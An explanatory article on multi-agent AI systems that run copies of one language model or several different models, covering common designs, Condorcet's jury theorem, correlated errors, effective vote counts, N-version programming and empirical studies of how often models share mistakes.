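# Multi-agent AI systems built on one model or on several

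## What is a multi-agent system built on one model?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together. In most current systems, an agent is a large language model (LLM) running in a loop. It produces text, calls a tool such as a web search or a code editor, reads what the tool returns, and continues until it has finished the task. LLMs are one kind of foundation model, which is a large trained model with many uses.

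*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of LLM-based multi-agent systems, describes these systems by the role of each agent, how the agents send messages, how they are linked, and how the work unfolds during a run. The designer also chooses a model for each agent to run on, and very often it is the same model for all of them. For example, the early research system CAMEL runs two instances of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, one playing an AI assistant and the other playing the user who gives it instructions, according to *Understanding Multi-Agent Reasoning with Large Language Models for Cartoon VQA* (2026).

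### Copies of a model

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, set during training. A copy, or instance, is one running session that uses those weights, and a provider can run thousands of copies at once. Copies don't share memory. Each has its own context, the text it is currently working from, and has access to what another copy has read or written only if it receives that text as a message or a file.

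The copies share the same weights but can differ in everything else, including their prompts, contexts, tools, and random draws. The draws matter because an LLM computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same prompt, context, tools, and draws would produce the same text, unless small numerical differences in the hardware changed the result.

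A homogeneous system is a multi-agent system in which every agent is a copy of one model. A heterogeneous, or mixed, system has agents on two or more models. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) formally defines a heterogeneous system as one in which at least two agents j and k have different underlying models, M_j ≠ M_k. A team with nine copies of one model and a single agent on another meets this condition, so the label alone gives little information about how mixed a team is.

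*Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) also counts a system as heterogeneous if it runs on one model but gives the agents very different personas (roles written into their prompts). Qi and colleagues include one-model systems whose agents have specialised responsibilities. The narrower definition, which requires more than one model, is more useful for comparing systems because it separates changes of prompt from changes of weights.

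### One task, four designs

Suppose a programmer has proposed a change to the login code of a web service, known as a pull request, and the team must decide whether to accept it. There are four common ways to use several agents to review the change.

In an orchestrator-and-subagents design, one agent splits the task, hands the parts to other agents and combines their results. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers using the company's GPT-5.6 models, uses a pull-request review as its main example. The developer sends the proposed change and asks for three agents, one to check correctness, one to check security and one to look for missing tests. The orchestrator, which OpenAI calls the root agent, creates the three subagents and assigns each an initial task. They work at the same time, each in its own context, so the security reviewer's notes do not clutter the context of the agent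 looking for missing tests. The root agent waits for their reports, can send follow-up work, reconciles findings that overlap or conflict, and writes the final review.

Much depends on how well the orchestrator divides the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that its lead agent at first gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic fixed this by giving every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

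In a voting ensemble, several agents each answer the whole task separately, and the system takes the most common answer. For the login code, nine copies might each read the entire change and answer "accept" or "reject", and the system accepts the change if six of them answer "accept". A program has to count the answers, so voting suits a yes-or-no decision or a number better than a written review. When the agents are copies of one model with the same prompt, this is the method that Yang and colleagues describe as self-consistency, in which a developer samples many answers from a model and takes the majority. They class it as a single-agent method, and the computation is the same whether nine agents answer once each or one agent answers nine times.

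In multi-agent debate the agents also start from the whole question, but then read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In Yang and colleagues' notation for the homogeneous version, agent j produces p(q, I_j) in round 1, where p is the model, q the question and I_j the agent's own instruction. In every later round t it produces p(q, O_{t−1}, I_j), where O_{t−1} is the set of all answers from the round before. All the agents share the same p, whereas in a mixed debate each agent has its own. After the last round a vote or a judge determines the final answer. In a debate over the login code, a copy that has noticed a flaw, such as old passwords still working, might point it out to the others. Experiments can test whether the others accept the correct argument or talk that copy out of it.

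Each round of debate requires another set of answers, which makes fair comparison awkward. Yang and colleagues therefore fix the total number of generations. For example, 16 generations can be used for 16 separate votes, or for a debate with two agents over eight rounds, four agents over four rounds, or eight agents over two rounds.

In the last design, which researchers often call a mixture of agents, several agents each write a complete review of the login change. Another agent reads all the reviews and writes its own, keeping what it finds convincing. A vote would discard a point that appears in only one draft, but this design can keep it if the final agent recognises its worth. Each drafter does the entire task, whereas subagents in orchestration do separate parts of it. The same software can often run both designs, and OpenAI's guide suggests using its feature for independent workstreams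 and for trying separate approaches to one problem.

All four designs need a selector, which turns several outputs into one. The selector can be a vote, a judge model, a synthesising model, or a test such as running the code. In a homogeneous system, a selector that is a model is usually another copy of the same model, so the same weights produce the candidates and choose among them.

### How agents can differ

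The ways in which agents differ form a ladder, ordered roughly by how much a designer has to change to move up.

In the least varied systems, agents differ only in their random draws. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws matter. The system divides the model's scores for the possible next pieces of text by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a value above 1 gives unlikely continuations a better chance. Nucleus sampling, another common setting, discards the least likely continuations and draws only from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes an experiment with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The experiment used a temperature of 1.2 and a nucleus sampling total of 0.95 to encourage varied responses. Copies also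 behave differently without such measures. Anthropic's engineers report that their agents make different decisions from one run to the next, even with identical prompts.

Copies of a model can also be given different prompts. A designer can ask one copy to act as a sceptical reviewer and another as the author's advocate, or give them different questions to answer, though all the copies still use the same weights. Qi and colleagues observe that most of the variation between agents in homogeneous systems comes from differences in their prompts. Writing a new prompt takes almost no effort, which explains much of this method's popularity.

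Beyond the prompt, agents can differ in their information and tools. Two copies with the same role can still reach different conclusions if only one has read the database schema. Products differ in how much they let agents share. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context containing its own system prompt, a message describing its task and, in most cases, the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the conversation so far or the files that the main agent has already read. Claude Code can also start a "fork", a subagent that inherits its parent's system prompt, tools, model and entire message history. A fork is about as close to a pure copy as a working agent gets, and it inherits any mistaken assumption in that history. Agents with separate contexts can also share material. For example, subagents and the coordinating agent share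 one file system in OpenAI's agent sessions, which its documentation illustrates with GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship.

At the highest level, agents differ in the model itself, and these differences vary in degree. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training several models together, orders them from smallest to largest: models that differ only in their state of training, models of one family that differ in size, and models that differ in architecture. Agents that differ in any of these ways have different weights, so they are no longer copies. But a large and a small model from one family may well have more in common than two models from different companies.

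Changing the model also changes ability, which complicates every experiment on model variety. The mixed team in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* consists of GPT-5 and three much smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. If such a team does better than ten copies of Qwen, the reason could be variety or the presence of GPT-5. To isolate the effect of variety, an experiment needs a best-single-model baseline, which is the score of a system made only of copies of the strongest model in the pool, at equal cost. The ladder therefore orders design changes, but it does not guarantee that agents on a higher rung make more independent errors than agents on a lower one.

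### Why one model is the usual default

Splitting work among subagents is now routine in software development, and the programmer Willison (2026) noted in March that coding agents widely support the pattern. In the major products, subagents share a model by default. The subagents in OpenAI's multi-agent feature use the model and tools of the request that started them. In Claude Code, a user-defined subagent runs on the model of the conversation that starts it, unless the user sets another. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that a custom agent in Codex, the company's coding agent, inherits the parent session's model if its definition doesn't specify one.

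Developers have good practical reasons to build a system on one model. They need only one provider contract, one set of data-protection terms, one bill and one prompt format. They also tune prompts and tool descriptions to the habits of a particular model, and adding a second model can require them to do that work again. Qi and colleagues point out that reusing the same interfaces and tools reduces engineering effort, and that coordination is simpler when no agent is much weaker than the others. A developer who has found the strongest model for a task also has reason to use it for every part of that task, because any mixture would include a weaker one.

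Running every agent on the same model can save money. Providers store the processed form of a prompt to avoid recomputing it, and only the model that processed the prompt can use the stored form. In Claude Code, a fork's first request reuses its parent's stored prompt, so a fork is cheaper than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same background.

A recent example of the one-model design is the "ultra" setting that OpenAI introduced in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship. It coordinates four agents in parallel by default, and according to OpenAI it works in the same way as the multi-agent feature for developers, whose subagents share a model. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), has results with and without ultra:

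| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating security flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

These are the company's own figures. They show that several copies can do better than one agent, though ultra uses more tokens (the small pieces of text in which providers measure and price usage), but not how a mixed team would have scored for the same money.

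Many systems also depart from the default, often to cut costs. Anthropic's 2025 research system used Claude Opus 4 as its lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for its subagents, so it counts as a mixed system even though Anthropic made both models. It outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. The engineers attribute the success of multi-agent systems mainly to the number of tokens they can use. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. The result is therefore little evidence for or against mixing models. Codex's sample configuration for reviewing pull requests uses GPT-5.4 as the reviewer and two smaller or faster OpenAI models to explore the code and check documentation. The savings can be large, since Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, cost a fifth as much per token as Sol at launch.

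### Working together and agreeing

Now suppose the team has three copies of one model review a change to its login code, and all three approve it. If each copy had an independent chance of missing a flaw, three approvals would be much stronger evidence than one. But if whatever hid the flaw from one copy would also hide it from the others, the second and third approvals add almost nothing, as when three people give the same advice because they all read the same article.

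A designer usually wants a group of agents to work together smoothly, interpreting instructions alike, handing over work without misunderstanding and producing parts that fit. The designer also wants the agents to catch each other's mistakes, so that their agreement is evidence that an answer is right. Using one model for all the agents may well help with the first goal and harm the second, because copies tend to treat the same input in similar ways. A voting ensemble gets all its value from differences in its members' errors and doesn't need smooth cooperation, since the members never communicate. An orchestrator that hands out separate parts of a job relies mostly on cooperation, at least until it asks one subagent to check another's work. The designer therefore has to decide how much of one property to give up for the other in each part of the system.

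## Why does agreement depend on independence?

Probability theory can be used to calculate how much three or five approvals are worth. The calculation starts from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, in a book on how groups reach correct decisions by majority vote.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns the probability that a group choosing between two answers, one of them right, will pick the right one by majority vote. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the original version assumes that the voters are equally competent, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, that each picks exactly one answer, and that they vote independently, without influence from each other or from any outside factor. Under these conditions, a larger group (with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller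 one, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as it grows.

Take five independent voters who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

Among five voters, there are 10 ways for exactly three to be right and 5 ways for exactly four to be right. If the voters are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With nine voters this rises to 90.1%, and with 21 to 97.4%. The gain is much slower when each voter is barely better than a coin toss. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a preprint on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, estimates that voters who are right 55% of the time would need about 1,400 votes to reduce the majority's error rate to one in a thousand.

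The theorem also implies that if each voter is right less than half the time, the probability of a correct majority falls towards zero as the group grows. Copies of one model can have this problem on some questions even when their average accuracy across all questions is well above one half.

### Copies that find the same questions hard

Two voters are independent if learning that one of them is wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. Copies of one model don't meet this condition across a range of questions. They all have the same weights, so their chance of a correct answer varies from question to question in the same way. A mistake by one copy is a sign that the question is one of the model's weak points, which makes a mistake by the next copy more likely. On any single question, with the same prompt, the copies are independent, because each makes its own random draws and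 none sees what the others write.

Suppose a copy is right with probability 0.95 on the 60% of questions that are easy and 0.325 on the 40% that are hard. Its average accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.70, the same as before. A majority of five copies is right 99.9% of the time on the easy questions but only 19.8% of the time on the hard ones. Each copy is more likely to be wrong than right on a hard question, and in that case the theorem implies that adding copies makes the majority less accurate. Overall, the majority is right 0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 0.198 = 67.8% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy.

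| Number of votes | Majority right, independent voters | Majority right, copies in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 69.5% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 67.8% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 65.3% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 61.9% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 60% |

In 100 questions, a single copy makes about 30 mistakes, 3 on easy questions and 27 on hard ones. A vote of five copies almost eliminates the mistakes on easy questions but raises those on hard questions from 27 to 32. Mistakes on easy questions are random, so when one copy errs, the others usually outvote it. Mistakes on hard questions are systematic because the weights make a wrong answer more likely than the right one, so copies that answer correctly are usually outvoted. Adding votes identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, but on these questions that answer is wrong.

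The same pattern holds beyond this artificial example. Aksu proves that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is less than 50% likely to be right. The proof excludes cases where the chance is exactly 50%. It also assumes that voters are independent once some shared factor is fixed, such as the question and its difficulty. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that this assumption holds for any unlimited pool of interchangeable voters, such as copies of a model with the same prompt.

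Voting can still help, however, when copies of a model find the same questions hard. If a copy is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 55% of the time on the rest, its average accuracy is again 70%, and the copies still tend to fail together. But each copy is right more than half the time on every question, so the majority's accuracy climbs towards 100% as copies are added, though more slowly than with independent voters. Five copies reach 78.3%, compared with 83.7% for five independent voters. Whether more copies help therefore depends on how many questions the model gets wrong more often than right, which can't be determined from its average accuracy.

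With more than two possible answers, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Aksu's version of the theorem for this case requires only that each voter be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. If a copy solves a hard arithmetic problem 32.5% of the time and otherwise gives one of many different wrong numbers, the right number will probably win a large vote. But if most of its failures produce the same wrong number, because the model repeats the same mistake, that number will win. The vote's accuracy therefore depends on both how often copies fail together and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

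### Unanimous and divided votes

Users who consult several agents usually see the votes without knowing the right answer, and how far they should trust a given vote also depends on independence. For five independent voters with 70% accuracy, each vote in the margin of victory multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.7/0.3. A 5–0 majority is right 98.6% of the time, while a 3–2 majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one voter alone. These figures don't apply to the copies in the example.

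| Vote | How often, independent voters | Majority right | How often, copies | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 98.6% | 52% | 89.3% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 92.7% | 27% | 50.4% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70.0% | 21% | 36.6% |

The copies are unanimous three times as often as independent voters, and their unanimous answers are more than seven times as likely to be wrong. All five copies are wrong together on 5.6% of questions, against 0.24% for independent voters. In the bottom row, a 3–2 vote among the copies is more likely to be wrong than right, because close votes happen almost only on hard questions, where the minority usually has the better answer.

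Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that good independent advisers often disagree. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. Such a split is normal, though a user might take it as a sign that something has gone wrong. If a panel disagrees less often than independent voters would, and neither easy questions nor differences in the advisers' accuracy explain the gap, this is evidence that the advisers' errors are linked. Sasahara and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as if they were independent.

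Linked errors also affect how many approvals a system should require. In the earlier login-code example, nine copies reviewed each change, and the system accepted it if at least six approved. Suppose a change has a flaw, and each copy has a 5% chance of missing it if it is among 60% of possible flaws, and a 67.5% chance if it is among the other 40%. The average chance of missing a flaw is 30%. If the copies' errors were independent, six or more would approve a flawed change 2.5% of the time. With the shared weak points, they do so 26.8% of the time. Requiring all nine to approve would cut this to 1.2%, but it would also block more sound changes. If each copy independently objected to 5% of sound changes, the stricter rule would block 37% of them, while the six-approval rule would block fewer than one in a thousand.

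*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that when agents' errors are correlated, even a very large committee still makes some errors, and the correlation can change which voting threshold gives the lowest loss. Its model, calibrated on the votes of 28 language models across four tasks, predicted losses on questions held back from the calibration. A designer who assumes independence may therefore choose the wrong threshold, and needs questions with known answers to find a better one.

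### The effective number of votes

A common way to summarise linked errors is the effective number of votes, the number of independent votes that would be as informative as the votes a system collects. Its formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same cluster, such as a village, tend to answer alike. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for votes by language models as follows.

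Give each copy a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a copy is right with probability p, the variance of its score, a measure of how widely the score spreads around its average, is p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two copies, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The variance of the average of n scores has two parts, n terms for the individual copies and n(n − 1) terms for the ordered pairs, each equal to ρp(1 − p). Adding them and dividing by n² gives

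Var(average) = p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For independent votes, the variance would be p(1 − p) / n. The correlated votes therefore have the same variance as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the effective number of independent voters approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, so even a small correlation can have a large effect. Aksu notes that with ρ = 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

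In the example with easy and hard questions, ρ is the variance of a copy's accuracy across questions divided by the variance of a single score:

ρ = [0.6 × (0.95 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.325 − 0.70)²] / (0.70 × 0.30) = 0.094 / 0.21 ≈ 0.45

Five copies therefore count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.45), or about 1.8 votes. Nine copies count as 2.0, and no number of copies counts as more than about 2.2. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found this much redundancy in a real panel of nine different models.

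The effective number of votes is based on the variance of the average vote, so it can overstate or understate the accuracy of the majority. Five copies in the example count as 1.8 votes, which suggests that they should do better than one copy, but their majority is right less often than a single copy. In the milder example, where copies are right 85% of the time on half the questions and 55% on the other half, ρ is about 0.11 and no number of copies counts as more than 9.3 votes. Nine independent voters would be right 90.1% of the time, yet the majority of enough of these copies is almost always right. A low effective number is a good reason to doubt that extra votes add much evidence, but finding out whether the vote helps requires a test on questions with known answers.

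Two further conditions apply when measuring it. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula compares the variances of raw errors directly only if all the voters have equal error variances. Copies with the same prompt meet this condition, but a team of strong and weak models does not. The correlation must also be between errors, because copies that are always right agree about everything, and that agreement is no reason to discount their votes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which applies the formula to repeated judgments by one model, therefore calculates the correlation separately for right and wrong items. Pooling the items would make an accurate judge look highly redundant because it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

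### A limit on information

Instead of voting, the agents might debate, or a synthesising model might read every draft. The formula for votes doesn't cover those designs. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses information theory to derive a limit that applies to all of them.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely carries one bit of uncertainty. Let X be the task, Y its right answer, and Z₁ to Zₙ the outputs of n calls to the agents. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the task, and H(Y | X, Z₁, …, Zₙ) is what remains after reading the outputs as well. The information that the agents supply is the difference:

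I(Z₁, …, Zₙ; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z₁, …, Zₙ) ≤ H(Y | X)

The inequality holds because uncertainty can't fall below zero. No set of agents, however large or varied, can provide more information about the answer than it takes to remove the uncertainty that remains given the task.

The total information the outputs give about Y is the sum of what each call adds. Call i adds I(Zᵢ; Y | X, Z₁, …, Zᵢ₋₁), the information about Y in its output that X and the earlier outputs did not already supply. These contributions can't be negative and their sum has a ceiling, so they must shrink towards zero as the calls continue. They approach zero sooner when the agents repeat each other.

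In the example with easy and hard questions, suppose that the right answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and that the user can't tell which questions are easy. The first vote gives the user 0.119 bits of information about the answer. A second, independent vote would add 0.100 bits, but a vote from a second copy of the same model adds only 0.039.

Adding copies made the majority less accurate, even though a new vote can't remove information, because a majority vote uses the information poorly. In the example, a selector that followed the majority on 5–0 and 4–1 votes but the minority on 3–2 votes would be right 73.4% of the time, better than either a single copy or the majority. To build it, a designer would have to know how often the majority is right in the model's close votes, and that could change with a different kind of question.

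The question "What is 17 × 24?" has only one right answer, so strictly there is no uncertainty and H(Y | X) is zero. The bound is useful for such tasks only if the uncertainty is taken to be that of someone who can't work out the answer unaided. The bound is also the same for a team of copies and a mixed team, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

To explain why varied teams might do better, Yang, Qu and colleagues add a model in which the answer consists of separate pieces of evidence. Each non-redundant source of information, which they call an effective channel, reveals any given piece with a fixed probability α. With K such channels, the expected share of uncertainty that remains is at most (1 − α)ᴷ, so the team with the larger product αK has the better guarantee. That team may not get better results, because actual results could exceed the guaranteed minimums by different amounts.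 The researchers also don't prove that using several models increases αK, and they call their assumptions idealised. The evidence on whether different prompts or models increase αK in practice comes from their experiments and their method of estimating the number of channels without knowing the right answers.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority's output. Designers proposed it for aircraft, railway signals and nuclear reactors. They expected separately written versions to fail independently, so that two would very rarely fail on the same input.

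*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each of the 27 programs only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran every program on one million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

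Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the observed failure rates would have led to about 127 such tests, roughly a tenth as many. Knight and Leveson's statistical test gave a value of 100.5, and any value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

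The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, the common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so shared teaching at one of them did not explain the pattern. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake, or that testing tends to remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones.

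Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. At most eight of the 27 programs failed on any one test, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time, as in the milder example above, where difficulty never pushes the voters' accuracy below one half. A system of three programs would have failed whenever two of them gave the wrong output, which would have happened more often than if their failures had been independent. The experiment was also limited to one problem and to programs of between 327 and 1,004 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

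Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this. If one model writes all the versions, we have more reason to expect shared mistakes than when 27 students wrote them, since the students at least had different educations and experience. Such mistakes are also hard to rule out by testing when the system must be extremely reliable. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center conclude that experiments can't justify assuming that versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak for engineers to take it as given.

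## How often do models make the same mistakes?

Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written specially to measure how often separate programs fail together. For language models, much of the data already exists. Public leaderboards test many models on the same multiple-choice questions and record every answer. Researchers can use these records to check how often two models miss the same question and whether they pick the same wrong option, both of which matter when models vote on an answer.

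### Agreement when both models are wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, compares more than 350 models on three sets of answers. The first comes from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The second comes from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and covers 71 models from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 14,042 four-option questions. For the third, the researchers asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

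For each pair of models on the two leaderboards, the agreement rate is the share of questions both got wrong on which they chose the same wrong option. Two models choosing at random among the wrong options would agree on a third of these questions on Helm and on 12.7% of them on Hugging Face, where there are more options.

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on Helm and 42.3% on Hugging Face. Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which can also process images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed, which is unsurprising because they share an ancestor. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of their joint errors, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated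 relationship between them. A developer who paired these two models for variety would have gained very little.

The résumé ratings have no answer key, so the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairings themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. This is weaker evidence than the leaderboard results, because any peculiarity in the human ratings would look like a mistake that all the models share.

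### Which models agree most

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair is associated with agreement, holding the others fixed. The table gives the estimates for agreement when both models are wrong. The last row is the sum of three regression terms.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models of average accuracy that share no company or architecture | 39.8% | 60.2% |
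| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Models of similar size also agreed more often on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy affects agreement much more than a shared company does. The regression predicts about 74% agreement for two accurate models from different companies, compared with 62% for two average models from the same company. A team that buys the best model from each of two companies may get less independence than a team that buys two average models from one company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, with a different measure, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

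One possible reason strong models make the same mistakes more often is that they share more flaws. Another is that the questions they still miss are unusual. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the right one and may especially attract accurate models. The answer key can also be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 items, and found 160 questions that every model had missed. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer marked as wrong, but in six of these the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such flaws exceptional, but they are likely to be most common where models agree most.

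### Effects on grading and hiring

Researchers often use a model as a judge when they have no answer key. To see how shared errors affect this, Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company on Helm, replaced the answer key with that model's answers, and graded all the other models against those answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

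Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a weaker model answers 60 correctly, and they are both right on 55. They are then both wrong on 15. If the judge's answers are used to grade the weaker model and the two give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15 questions, the weaker model scores 55 + 9 = 64 instead of 60. If they agreed at the chance level of one third, they would match on only 5 of the 15, and the weaker model would get its true score of 60. A strong model gets no credit for right answers to questions the judge got wrong.

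The researchers simulated firms that use models to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the 20 firms used different models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model and the same ranking, they would interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get no interview. Using different models therefore excluded far fewer applicants than a single shared ranking would, but far more than independent random rankings would. Some of the 20% may have been rightly excluded, since some résumés fit none of the jobs.

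In a fuller simulation, each firm could hire one person and applicants had preferences among firms. Judged by how often the applicants whom humans rated highest were hired, firms did worst when they all used the same model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those models were more correlated than a random mix, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who were hired got firms they liked better when all firms used one model, because the same few people received most of the offers and could choose among them. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job when all firms used one model, and about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

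### A copy compared with a different model

These figures compare different models, but to know how much independence a second model adds, we also need to know how often a model repeats its own mistakes. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, shuffling the order of the options. The questions came from a reading test, but he removed the passages, so the model often had to guess. On three questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, so running more copies would not have helped.

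Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested both copies of the same model and different models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They defined the error as the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the estimate and the true value, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1. Fifteen open models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions, and they repeated the analysis on two smaller sets.

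| Questions | Error correlation, two answers from one model | Error correlation, answers from different models |
|---|---|---|
| Main set of Fermi questions (529) | 0.906 | 0.591 |
| Science Olympiad Fermi questions (500) | 0.887 | 0.557 |
| Estimating objects in a container (15) | 0.733 | 0.368 |

On the main set, 30 answers from copies of one model count as 1.10 effective votes, while 30 answers from different models count as 1.65. Answers from different models are clearly more independent, but the gain is modest. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been between 74% and 79% if the copies had been independent and had no systematic error on any question.

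The experiment also supports the assumption that copies are independent on any single question. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted each model's average error on a question, the remaining errors of two copies had a correlation between −0.010 and 0.032. Without that subtraction, the copies' errors are correlated because they share the model's average error, which is large. Averaging the copies' answers removes only the random part of the error, which was small. Raising the temperature changed a team's error by at most about 1%.

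The results may not carry over to stronger models. Eleven of the 15 models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and a single answer was within about a factor of three of the truth on only 12% to 34% of the main questions. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which accounts for some of the correlation between their errors. After the researchers removed this trend, the correlation between two models' average errors was still 0.60 to 0.69. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they could not detect a higher correlation between models of the same family, but they had few such pairs to compare among 15 models.

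### Newer models and other tasks

Most of the models in Kim and colleagues' data are now old, but *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) includes newer ones such as GPT-5.6. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and collected five answers per question from each. For each pair of models, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. To correct for wrong answers that attract almost every model, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question tend to match. The average pair scored around 0.14 on the resulting scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

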